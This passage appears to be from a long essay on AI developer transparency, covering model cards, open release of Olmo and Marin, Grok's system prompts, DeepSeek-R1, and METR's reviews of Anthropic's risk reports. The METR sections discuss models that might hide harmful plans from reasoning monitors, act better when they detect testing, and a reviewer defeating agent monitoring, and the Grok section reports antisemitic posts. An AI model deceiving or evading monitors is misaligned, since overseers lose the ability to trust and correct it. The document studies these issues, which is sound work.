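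The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a decision record. Companies that sign it agree to tell the AI Office why they consider the risks of their most advanced models acceptable, what would change that judgement and how they decided to go ahead. The public may see a summary. A European official could learn much more about a developer's reasoning than a reader of its system card could, but the public would have to trust the official to read the documents carefully and act on them.

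### What a complete form leaves out

The Index provides good evidence that companies disclose more when asked directly. In 2024 its team asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and the companies published information they already had but had not made public, on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company that the team had also scored in 2023 disclosed something new.

Companies may not publish much that nobody asks for, though, and the current questions are mostly about facts. In the 2025 edition, a company has to state the purpose of each method it uses to process data, which is a small part of a design rationale. None of the 100 indicators covers the options a company rejected or the objections its staff raised. The invented company could list every filter it used, give the purpose of each and earn full marks for data processing without mentioning the pathogen filter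 it did not use.

Forms also make it easy to give short, safe answers. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that developers often dealt with limitations and risks in brief notes and disclaimers, and the researchers suspect that some developers treat model cards as marketing. A company can fill in the "limitations" section by writing that the model may make mistakes, which is true of every model. Lawyers may prefer that sentence to a specific one, because a specific claim is easier to prove false.

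Standard cards would be more useful if they had a heading for the options that staff considered and another for their objections. If the company left the objections section blank for the June model, R.K. would know that the card was incomplete and could say so. But the company could also write that "staff discussed a range of approaches to filtering". That would be accurate, but readers would not learn that the company had chosen two benchmark points over nine more days of testing.

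## The case for releasing code, data and weights

A company can only report what it knows, however many headings the form has. Suppose some of the questions in the invented company's general-knowledge benchmark also appeared in its training data, on web pages about infectious diseases that the pathogen filter would have removed. The unfiltered test model would have seen some of the answers in advance, so its two-point lead would not be evidence that the filter did harm. The entry of 14 March would be honest but wrong, and nobody at the company would know. Someone with the training data could find the error by searching the data for the benchmark questions.

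The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, publishes the data, code and weights of its Olmo language models, as well as checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust should come from independent researchers examining this evidence, and credits several outside studies to Olmo's openness. Ai2 is defending its own practice, but two of the studies show what each kind of material is useful for.

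### What outsiders found in Olmo

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by searching for matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that such searches miss because they are worded differently, but that still teach a model how to solve a test question. They searched a 1% sample of the data from Olmo 3's main training and all the data from its later training. They used software to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches to each test question were real duplicates.

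They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. None of the standard filtering methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found that the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported the model's scores. Olmo 3's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think the copied puzzles probably explain the rise. Ai2 had filtered its data and presumably believed the filtering had worked, so even a completely candid log would have recorded the 4.5-point gain without mentioning the copied puzzles. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

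To measure how much reworded duplicates matter, the researchers further trained two versions of each model, one on 10,000 ordinary examples and the other on the same set with 500 examples replaced by reworded murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark. On mysteries that neither version had seen, the Olmo 3 version trained with the reworded mysteries scored 11.4 points higher. More than half of that gap appeared because the version trained only on ordinary examples got worse late in training, which makes the Olmo result less reliable. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models showed gaps of 9.9 and 11.4 points, and their versions trained only on ordinary examples had improved.

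This experiment required only Qwen's weights, which Alibaba publishes. Nobody outside the company can repeat the search for duplicates on Qwen, because Alibaba keeps the training data private.

The other study is about drug names, many of which have standard endings, such as "-cillin" for penicillin-type antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and found that language models often described them as real medicines. Anyone with query access can do that test, and the researchers did it on closed models from Google and OpenAI too. It is harder to tell whether a model knows a real drug or is guessing from the ending. For each of 653 real drugs, they compared the probability *p* that the model gave to the right answer for different versions of the name:

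affix score = (*p*(invented stem, real ending) − *p*(wholly invented name)) ÷ (*p*(real name) − *p*(wholly invented name))

If those probabilities were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, the score would be 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so the ending alone would account for three quarters of the model's apparent knowledge. In a multiple-choice test, Olmo relied mainly on the ending for 120 drugs and on the full name for 115. For 384 others, the researchers could not reliably distinguish its responses to the real name and an invented one.

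Asking the model how it reached its answers revealed little. The researchers asked Olmo to explain its answers for 70 real drugs where it had relied on the name's ending. It chose the right definition 56 times but mentioned the ending in only three of those explanations. Guessing from the ending can be dangerous. In one answer, Olmo attributed the effects of naphazoline, a decongestant, to antazoline, an antihistamine.

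Mo and colleagues used the weights to copy internal activity from one run of the model into another, which let them trace the effect of the ending to the model's early and middle layers. They used the training data to count how often each drug appeared, and found that Olmo relied somewhat more on the endings of rarer names in the multiple-choice test (a weak correlation of −0.21). The checkpoints showed that it learned to use endings before it learned whole names. Ai2 says a fully open model was essential to all the studies it credits. That is true of the drug counts and the checkpoint analysis, but the researchers repeated the work on internal activity with a Qwen model, using only its weights.

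### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues argue more generally against relying on queries, because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and a model may behave dangerously only on unusual ones. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. Code, data and documentation help the auditor decide where to look. But this argument is about auditors, and Casper and colleagues discuss legal and technical safeguards that would let auditors do this work without the company publishing anything.

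*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) defines three classes of release for developers who publish. Each class includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer adds | What outsiders could then check about the June model |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model design, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, data card | How it behaves, including after further training |
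| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data | Whether they get the same test results |
| I, Open Science | Training data, the code that prepared it, checkpoints, research paper | Whether the data included pathogen documents or benchmark questions |

The pathogen filter would be part of the code that prepares the data, so a company could reach Class II without showing whether it used one. Almost everything in a release needs an open licence, but training data is exempt because much of it is under copyright. BLOOM does not qualify as open because its licence restricts what people may do with it. Developers classify their own models, and White and colleagues rely on other people to report false claims.

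None of the classes requires a record of decisions. The closest items are the research paper and the log files that software produces during training.

### Marin's public mistakes

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, publishes such a record along with its code, data and weights. Kilaru and Hall (2025) call it an "open lab" in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*. According to Marin, every experiment has its own public discussion page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links these pages to charts from the runs and gives short conclusions. The team also writes retrospectives. They warn that the one on their first large model may contain minor inaccuracies because they wrote it after the run, but readers can check it against the original pages.

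Outsiders watched Marin train a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. When the loss kept jumping, some told the team that the run was doomed. One suggested skipping unusually large updates, which made the jumps smaller but did not stop them. The team eventually had to change the model's design.

Near the end of the run, Marin's model scored 54.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. It did much better when the team formatted the questions differently. The team found that a bundle of maths data contained GSM8K's test questions. It had changed its code to leave out the file containing them, but the run used a copy of the data saved before the change. The leaked questions lacked the tags that the standard test puts around calculations, and the team thinks the model had learned the untagged version so well that it did worse when the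 tags were present.

Test questions had leaked into the training data. A reader can learn why from the log, but somebody who read only the corrected code would have concluded that there was no leak. Still, the log alone cannot show whether the leak caused the low score. The team retrained from an earlier checkpoint with different maths data and better shuffling, and the score rose to 69.1%. Because they changed several things at once, that result cannot show how much of the rise came from removing the leak. The model had also done badly on another maths benchmark that the team had no reason to think had leaked.

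With Marin's code and data, another lab could repeat the last phase and remove only the leaked file. It would be expensive. The phase covered 1.07 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the lab would need about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (1.07 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations,

or nearly half as many as Meta used to train OPT-175B. A smaller model would give a cheaper but less direct answer.

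Outsiders could check the old shuffling method without training a model. It took the document at position (*ax* + *b*) mod *N* in a dataset of *N* documents, where *x* counts up from zero. With *N* = 100, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the model reads documents 0, 3, 6 and so on. If the first 50 documents are textbooks and the rest are forum posts, it reads 17 textbooks in a row and then 17 forum posts. The team suspected that long stretches of similar documents had caused a sudden shift in the loss. The retrospective gives the formula but not the step sizes *a* used in the training run. Someone with the code and data could work out the actual order and see whether similar documents were grouped together.

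### Grok's system prompts

Most companies will not publish as much as Marin, but some publish a small part of a system, such as the system prompt, the written instructions a company gives a chatbot before each conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI did not explain how anyone had been able to make the unauthorised change.

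The prompts soon proved useful. In July, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that Grok had shifted to the right after xAI changed its instructions. The new instructions told it to assume that media opinions were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could support. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the prompt, and The Decoder reported that the text at fault also encouraged politically incorrect statements. The instructions Hansen pointed to were therefore probably close to the cause. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI had removed old code to fix the problem, and outsiders did not have that code, so they could not check xAI's account of how the instruction got into the prompt.

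Users then noticed that a new version, Grok 4, searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The Decoder pointed out that its official prompt did not tell it to do so. xAI said that Grok, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none and looked for what its maker thought. The company changed the prompt, and the programmer Simon Willison found the new line, which said that responses must come from "independent analysis". The published prompts helped outsiders rule out an obvious explanation and see the fix, but they would have needed at least the weights to test xAI's own explanation.

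They also had to assume that Grok was using the prompt published on GitHub. Critics of open release raise the same problem with weights, because a company can publish one model and run another. Gao and colleagues' comparison of Llama services partly answers this, since they needed Meta's public weights to find the 11 services whose outputs differed from the published model's. Cryptographic methods might give firmer proof that a service runs the published weights. But checking the weights would not have helped anyone find xAI's outdated instruction, which was outside the model.

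### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing data

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Media reports soon suggested that DeepSeek had trained it on the output of OpenAI's models. The weights were not enough to establish whether this was true, because R1 could sound like ChatGPT either if DeepSeek had collected ChatGPT's answers on purpose or if R1 had learned from answers that other people had posted online.

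DeepSeek told the referees who reviewed its R1 paper for *Nature*, in writing, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The supplement to the DeepSeek-AI team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) says the underlying model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It also says DeepSeek did not intentionally add such answers in the last phase of that training.

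DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders could not search it for OpenAI's output. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure of DeepSeek's denial that it had copied OpenAI, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the method suggested it worked well without OpenAI's output. Those attempts are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy OpenAI, but they don't show that it didn't. Another researcher, Huan Sun, found the denial as convincing as one could expect in a publication. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* was more critical, citing opaque training data and results that were hard to reproduce.

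Critics can fairly say that people still had to ask why R1 behaved as it did after its weights were released. The review brought out information that couldn't be found in the weights, including a training cost of $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. The supplement also has a section on unsuccessful attempts. Advocates of open release would say that DeepSeek should have published the data as well. Searching the data for OpenAI's answers would have provided better evidence than a denial, as long as people had grounds to believe the data was complete.

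### Misuse, expertise and bad publicity

The most serious objection to publishing weights is that developers cannot take them back or monitor what people do with them. White and colleagues acknowledge both problems and cite a review which concluded that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks. But that conclusion is about open models in general, and does not settle whether the invented company should release a model that might help someone make a pathogen. A better reply is that outsiders do not always need the weights. The copied ZebraLogic puzzles were in the training data, and a company could publish that data while keeping its model private. Even publishing the data would be risky for the June model, because it includes the pathogen documents that the filter would have removed.

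Inspecting a model can take fairly little computing power, although critics point out that few people are able to do it. Spiesberger and colleagues needed eight GPUs for about two days to process Olmo's data, which a university group could manage. The company does not choose who inspects an open model, and a second group can repeat the search if it doubts the first group's results. The public still depends on somebody deciding to look, and most open models will probably never get as much attention as Olmo.

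Companies may have a more ordinary reason to refuse. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to assume Olmo is unusually contaminated, since they could find the contamination only because Ai2 had published the data. If the invented company published its data and somebody found benchmark questions in it, the company would have to explain its inflated scores in public, while a competitor with the same problem but private data would not.

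## The case for outside reviewers who see the private record

A company can also let someone check its data without publishing it. The invented company could invite a few outsiders to search the training data for benchmark questions, read the team's messages from the week of 14 March and talk to R.K. They would publish their conclusions and keep the pathogen documents private. The public would not see the evidence, but it would hear from people who had seen it and did not work for the company.

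These reviewers could also look for omissions, which readers of a published document can't do. When Anthropic published a long risk report in August 2026, the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it moderately good news "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Someone with access to the private records can check whether anything was left out.

Anthropic made its own case for high-access reviews in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help people misuse its models, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

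Much of the public evidence about how outside review works comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

### The first review, step by step

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how METR checked that conclusion:

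1. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a full draft, including the redactions it planned to make. It also shared an internal review by its own Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its tests and earlier evidence about the abilities of its model Claude Opus 4.
2. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its analysis depended on. One was that Anthropic had not held back any other information that researchers would consider essential. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers.
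3. METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of relevant violations of its safety policy.
4. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic called for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately.
5. Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments, and METR revised its review to match.
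6. Anthropic read the review before publication, as a nondisclosure agreement required, and made no changes. METR published it on 28 October.

One of METR's follow-up questions exposed a mistake in Anthropic's checklist. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic used this text as part of its evidence that the model could not reliably hide a harmful plan. That evidence is weaker if training rewarded the model for making its reasoning look harmless. Anthropic had answered on the checklist that training put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The staff who filled in the checklist seem to have believed their first answer, so a candid log would probably have contained the same error.

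Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, which METR could not directly verify. METR had also interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one interview is a weak test. If one relevant employee in ten knew about an omission and would mention it, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of revealing it. Fifteen such interviews would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Volunteers are not a random sample, so the real chances could be higher or lower.

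METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model.

An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, though some in the final version were new. The public therefore got a better report but could not see how well Anthropic had argued before METR helped.

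### How readers learn what is missing

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any of the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research.

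METR found these redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Without that confirmation, readers might have wondered whether Anthropic had also changed passages that looked complete. METR named only one group of redactions that mattered to its conclusions, the estimates and details comparing Opus 4 with the models before and after it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a short description of this material to the public report.

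Readers learn little from a redaction mark alone. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can tell that an appendix exists, but not what it is about or whether the report's conclusions depend on it.

METR has since put a statement near the top of several reports telling readers whether redactions affected its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions. For METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato of METR went further and listed what was missing, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning.

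Readers can't check a redaction statement themselves, but people who have read the redacted text can contradict a false one. Anthropic let its technical employees and the Stress-Testing Team read the text it had cut from its February 2026 sabotage report. If the invented company did the same, R.K. could see whether a reviewer had described the missing passages fairly.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

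In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time it published two reviews, one of the original report it received on 11 February and one of a revised version dated 3 March, and recommended reading the first. This avoided the problem with the 2025 review, because readers could see what METR thought of Anthropic's unaided argument.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 for bad behaviour, but the model may have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor bad behaviour that those tests had missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

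The next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

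METR thought the survey had too few participants and too few answer options, and its own research had shown that people judge such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This may well have been an honest mistake, and it probably made little difference to the result, but readers normally can't find such mistakes without the individual answers. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

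METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since Opus 4.6's release. Its own tests suggested the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

A newspaper could accurately have reported in May that outside experts agreed with Anthropic about the risk. But anyone deciding whether to rely on the company's reasoning would also need to know that the experts found the argument inadequate, and that much of the better evidence came from after the release. METR could not have cited months of public use if Anthropic had still been deciding whether to release the model.

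### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR published two reviews of the August 2026 report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

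The second review revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

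METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not simply false. But a factor of 1.2 is also less than two, and readers could not tell how close to two Anthropic thought the factor was.

The difference mattered for safety as well as for accuracy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. People who had read only the public report learned this on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after Anthropic published that report.

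This is good evidence for high-access review, because nobody could have found the difference by reading the public report more carefully. It also shows what a company can leave out of a true statement, as the invented company does when its page for the June release omits R.K.'s objection.

### Evidence that could help competitors

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

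In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that the company's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the earlier rate, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The public can follow only part of the argument for that estimate because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

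The main remaining evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks. According to Brinsa, it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. But other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A factor of 1.1 would mean the rate of improvement had barely changed. METR's overall judgement also draws on the private evidence, so a sceptical reader can't tell how much that evidence should narrow the range.

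Anthropic's redactions cast serious doubt on the assumption behind publishing logs, which is that reasoning is safer to release than code. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the material METR saw included measurements from different stages of training, forecasts for a future model and analyses of how much AI was helping. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold its research back. A competitor could not run any of this, but could use it to decide where to spend its money.

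An ordinary log could reveal just as much. Suppose the invented company wrote, "The new training method matched the old one with a third of the computing power." Even without the code, a competitor would learn that the method was worth developing. An entry about three failed methods could let the competitor skip three experiments. The company might therefore most want to hide the entries that are most informative about its progress.

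According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the missing details had commercial value and might show competitors how to speed up their own research. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the company for the missing details.

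There is also a safety argument for secrecy, since people who worry that AI research is moving too fast have reason not to want every developer to learn how Anthropic sped up. But those people have the most use for evidence of how fast it is moving. The redactions benefit Anthropic commercially whatever its reason for making them, and an outsider can't easily tell how much safety and commercial interest each contributed to the decision.

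### Claude's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic also had one of its own models review the August report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the result at the end of its section on misalignment, the possibility that a model will pursue goals its developers did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew, and the model finished its review in 24 minutes.

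Claude began its review by declaring a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. It said one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also said that a system for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked in. Finally, it objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident Claude considered among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models were aligned, when the company could have published a less detailed account.

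Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, but it published the report anyway. The public still does not know what happened in the redacted incident.

Claude's review also disclosed that the decision to raise the risk rating from "very low" to "low" had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. R.K.'s dissent adds the same kind of information to the invented log. Readers learned that the rating was a close decision, though not who had objected or why.

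The review is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. Anthropic trained the reviewer, Mythos 5, chose what it could read, wrote its instructions and published its answer. Mythos 5 was also one of the models the section assessed. If it had hidden goals, its review would be least reliable when people most needed it, so a favourable answer would prove very little.

The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise, since they went against Anthropic's interest and the company agreed with them. They are also specific enough for a person to check. A human reviewer could look up the data system's failures in Anthropic's records, but probably would not have found them in 24 minutes. Claude's review could therefore help an outside reviewer decide where to look.

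### Who controls the reviewer

According to Anthropic, its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test fairly well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, although it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026, so it probably doesn't need Anthropic's money.

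Reviewers' dependence on the company for access is a harder problem. METR could not have done its November study if Anthropic had refused, and Anthropic could also decline individual requests. METR acknowledges that several leading AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A reviewer that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no fee.

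METR's record gives some reason to trust it without relying on its promises, which fits O'Neill's idea that trust should follow evidence of reliability. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In October, Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. In November, METR published the difference between the public and private reports.

When a company can veto a review, however, the public sees only the reviews it allows. Anthropic did not use its veto over the October 2026 review, but a reader who knew only of several favourable reviews could not rule out an unpublished, unfavourable one. The November terms were better for readers because, although Anthropic could remove any non-public information, METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

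Anthropic also mostly decides when a review happens. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside review of the risk reports but, according to The Next Web, had not done so when the August report came out. A reviewer who looks at only one section can miss serious problems elsewhere, and reviewers can't check a report against records that were never kept. In August, Anthropic disclosed a long-running failure of its bioweapon safeguards that its February report had missed.

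Reviewers need to test some claims as well as read them. Anthropic relies partly on software that monitors its AI agents. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of that monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. For the November study, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Giving a reviewer secrets creates a risk for the company too, because attackers then have another place to steal them from. METR (2026) reports two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models, and in May they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

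Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about this that an auditor could confirm or reject. An auditor therefore has to use judgement, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from judgements that other experts can't examine.

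The METR reviews support both sides of this argument. Anyone with the survey responses could establish that one answer was missing, and anyone with both versions of the August report could compare the sentences. On such questions, the public loses little by relying on one careful reviewer. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence about Anthropic's speed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Other experts, who did not see that evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

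Most people will see even less of the reasoning than those experts did. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported from METR's study that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary of the main estimate, but it leaves out the wide range and the limit to well-specified tasks.

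### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside review may soon become more common. In September 2026, Anthropic and other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic was already working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to several others. More reviewers would help with Cotra's objection if two of them could read the same evidence and publish separate conclusions. A company would also find it harder to punish one reviewer for an unwelcome finding if others would report the same thing.

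But an auditor that a company hires depends on it for money and can lose a valuable client by being too critical. METR has avoided this dependence. The terms of access will matter just as much. An auditor at the invented company might ask to see R.K.'s messages from the week of 14 March. If the company refused, and the contract stopped the auditor from mentioning the refusal, the public would read a favourable report and never learn that the messages existed.

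## Whether the written reasons are the real reasons

If the company handed over R.K.'s messages from the week of 14 March and they matched the log, the auditor would know that the team had given the same reason in two places. The team might still have dropped the filter mainly because it wanted to start the main run on Monday, and used the two-point loss as a respectable justification. People often can't tell which of several reasons led to a decision, and they choose their words partly for whoever might read them.

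### Design rationale in software engineering

In 1970 Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel proposed a method for writing down decisions about planning problems, and software researchers later adopted it. People record an issue, the positions they could take on it, and the arguments for and against each position. In the invented entry, the issue is what to do about the filter, the positions are to keep it, loosen it or drop it, and R.K.'s point about noise is an argument against dropping it. People add to the record as the discussion goes on, so it gives some idea of how the team reached its answer.

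Allan MacLean and colleagues proposed a different method in 1991, based on questions, options and criteria. The team judges every option against the same criteria, which for the filter might look like this:

| Option | General knowledge | Protection against misuse | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter | Worse, if the two points are real | Better | None |
| Loosen it and test again | Unknown | Unknown | Nine days |
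| Drop it | Better, if the two points are real | Worse | None |

The table shows that the entry of 14 March gives the downside of keeping the filter but not how much safer the filter would have made the model. However, MacLean and colleagues saw the rationale their method produces as something designers construct alongside the product to explain why it is the way it is, not as a history of the decision. A team could draw up the table after making its choice and pick criteria that favoured the option it already wanted.

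Few teams kept up either kind of record. Designers had to stop in the middle of a discussion to decide whether a remark was a position or an argument, and most of the benefit went to people who joined the project later. The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin had warned in the 1980s that software for groups tends to fail when some people do the extra work and others get the benefit. A public log would make this problem worse, because the engineers would write it for the benefit of strangers, who might use it to criticise them.

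The architecture decision record, which the programmer Michael Nygard described in 2011, requires much less. It is a page or two of plain text, stored with the code, that covers the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. If the team later changes its mind, it marks the old record as superseded and leaves it in place. Many software teams now keep these records. Some later versions of the template add a heading for rejected options, but Nygard's has none, so a team could fill it in completely without mentioning the looser filter.

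### Faking a rational process

The best-known defence of tidying up the record is Parnas and Clements's *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986). Parnas and Clements argue that no software project has ever gone from requirements to finished program by a series of justified steps. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers learn things halfway through that force them to backtrack, and some projects begin because somebody wants to try out a favourite idea. They advise teams to write the documents a rational process would have produced and, when the plan changes, to rewrite the affected documents "to look as if the change had been the original design".

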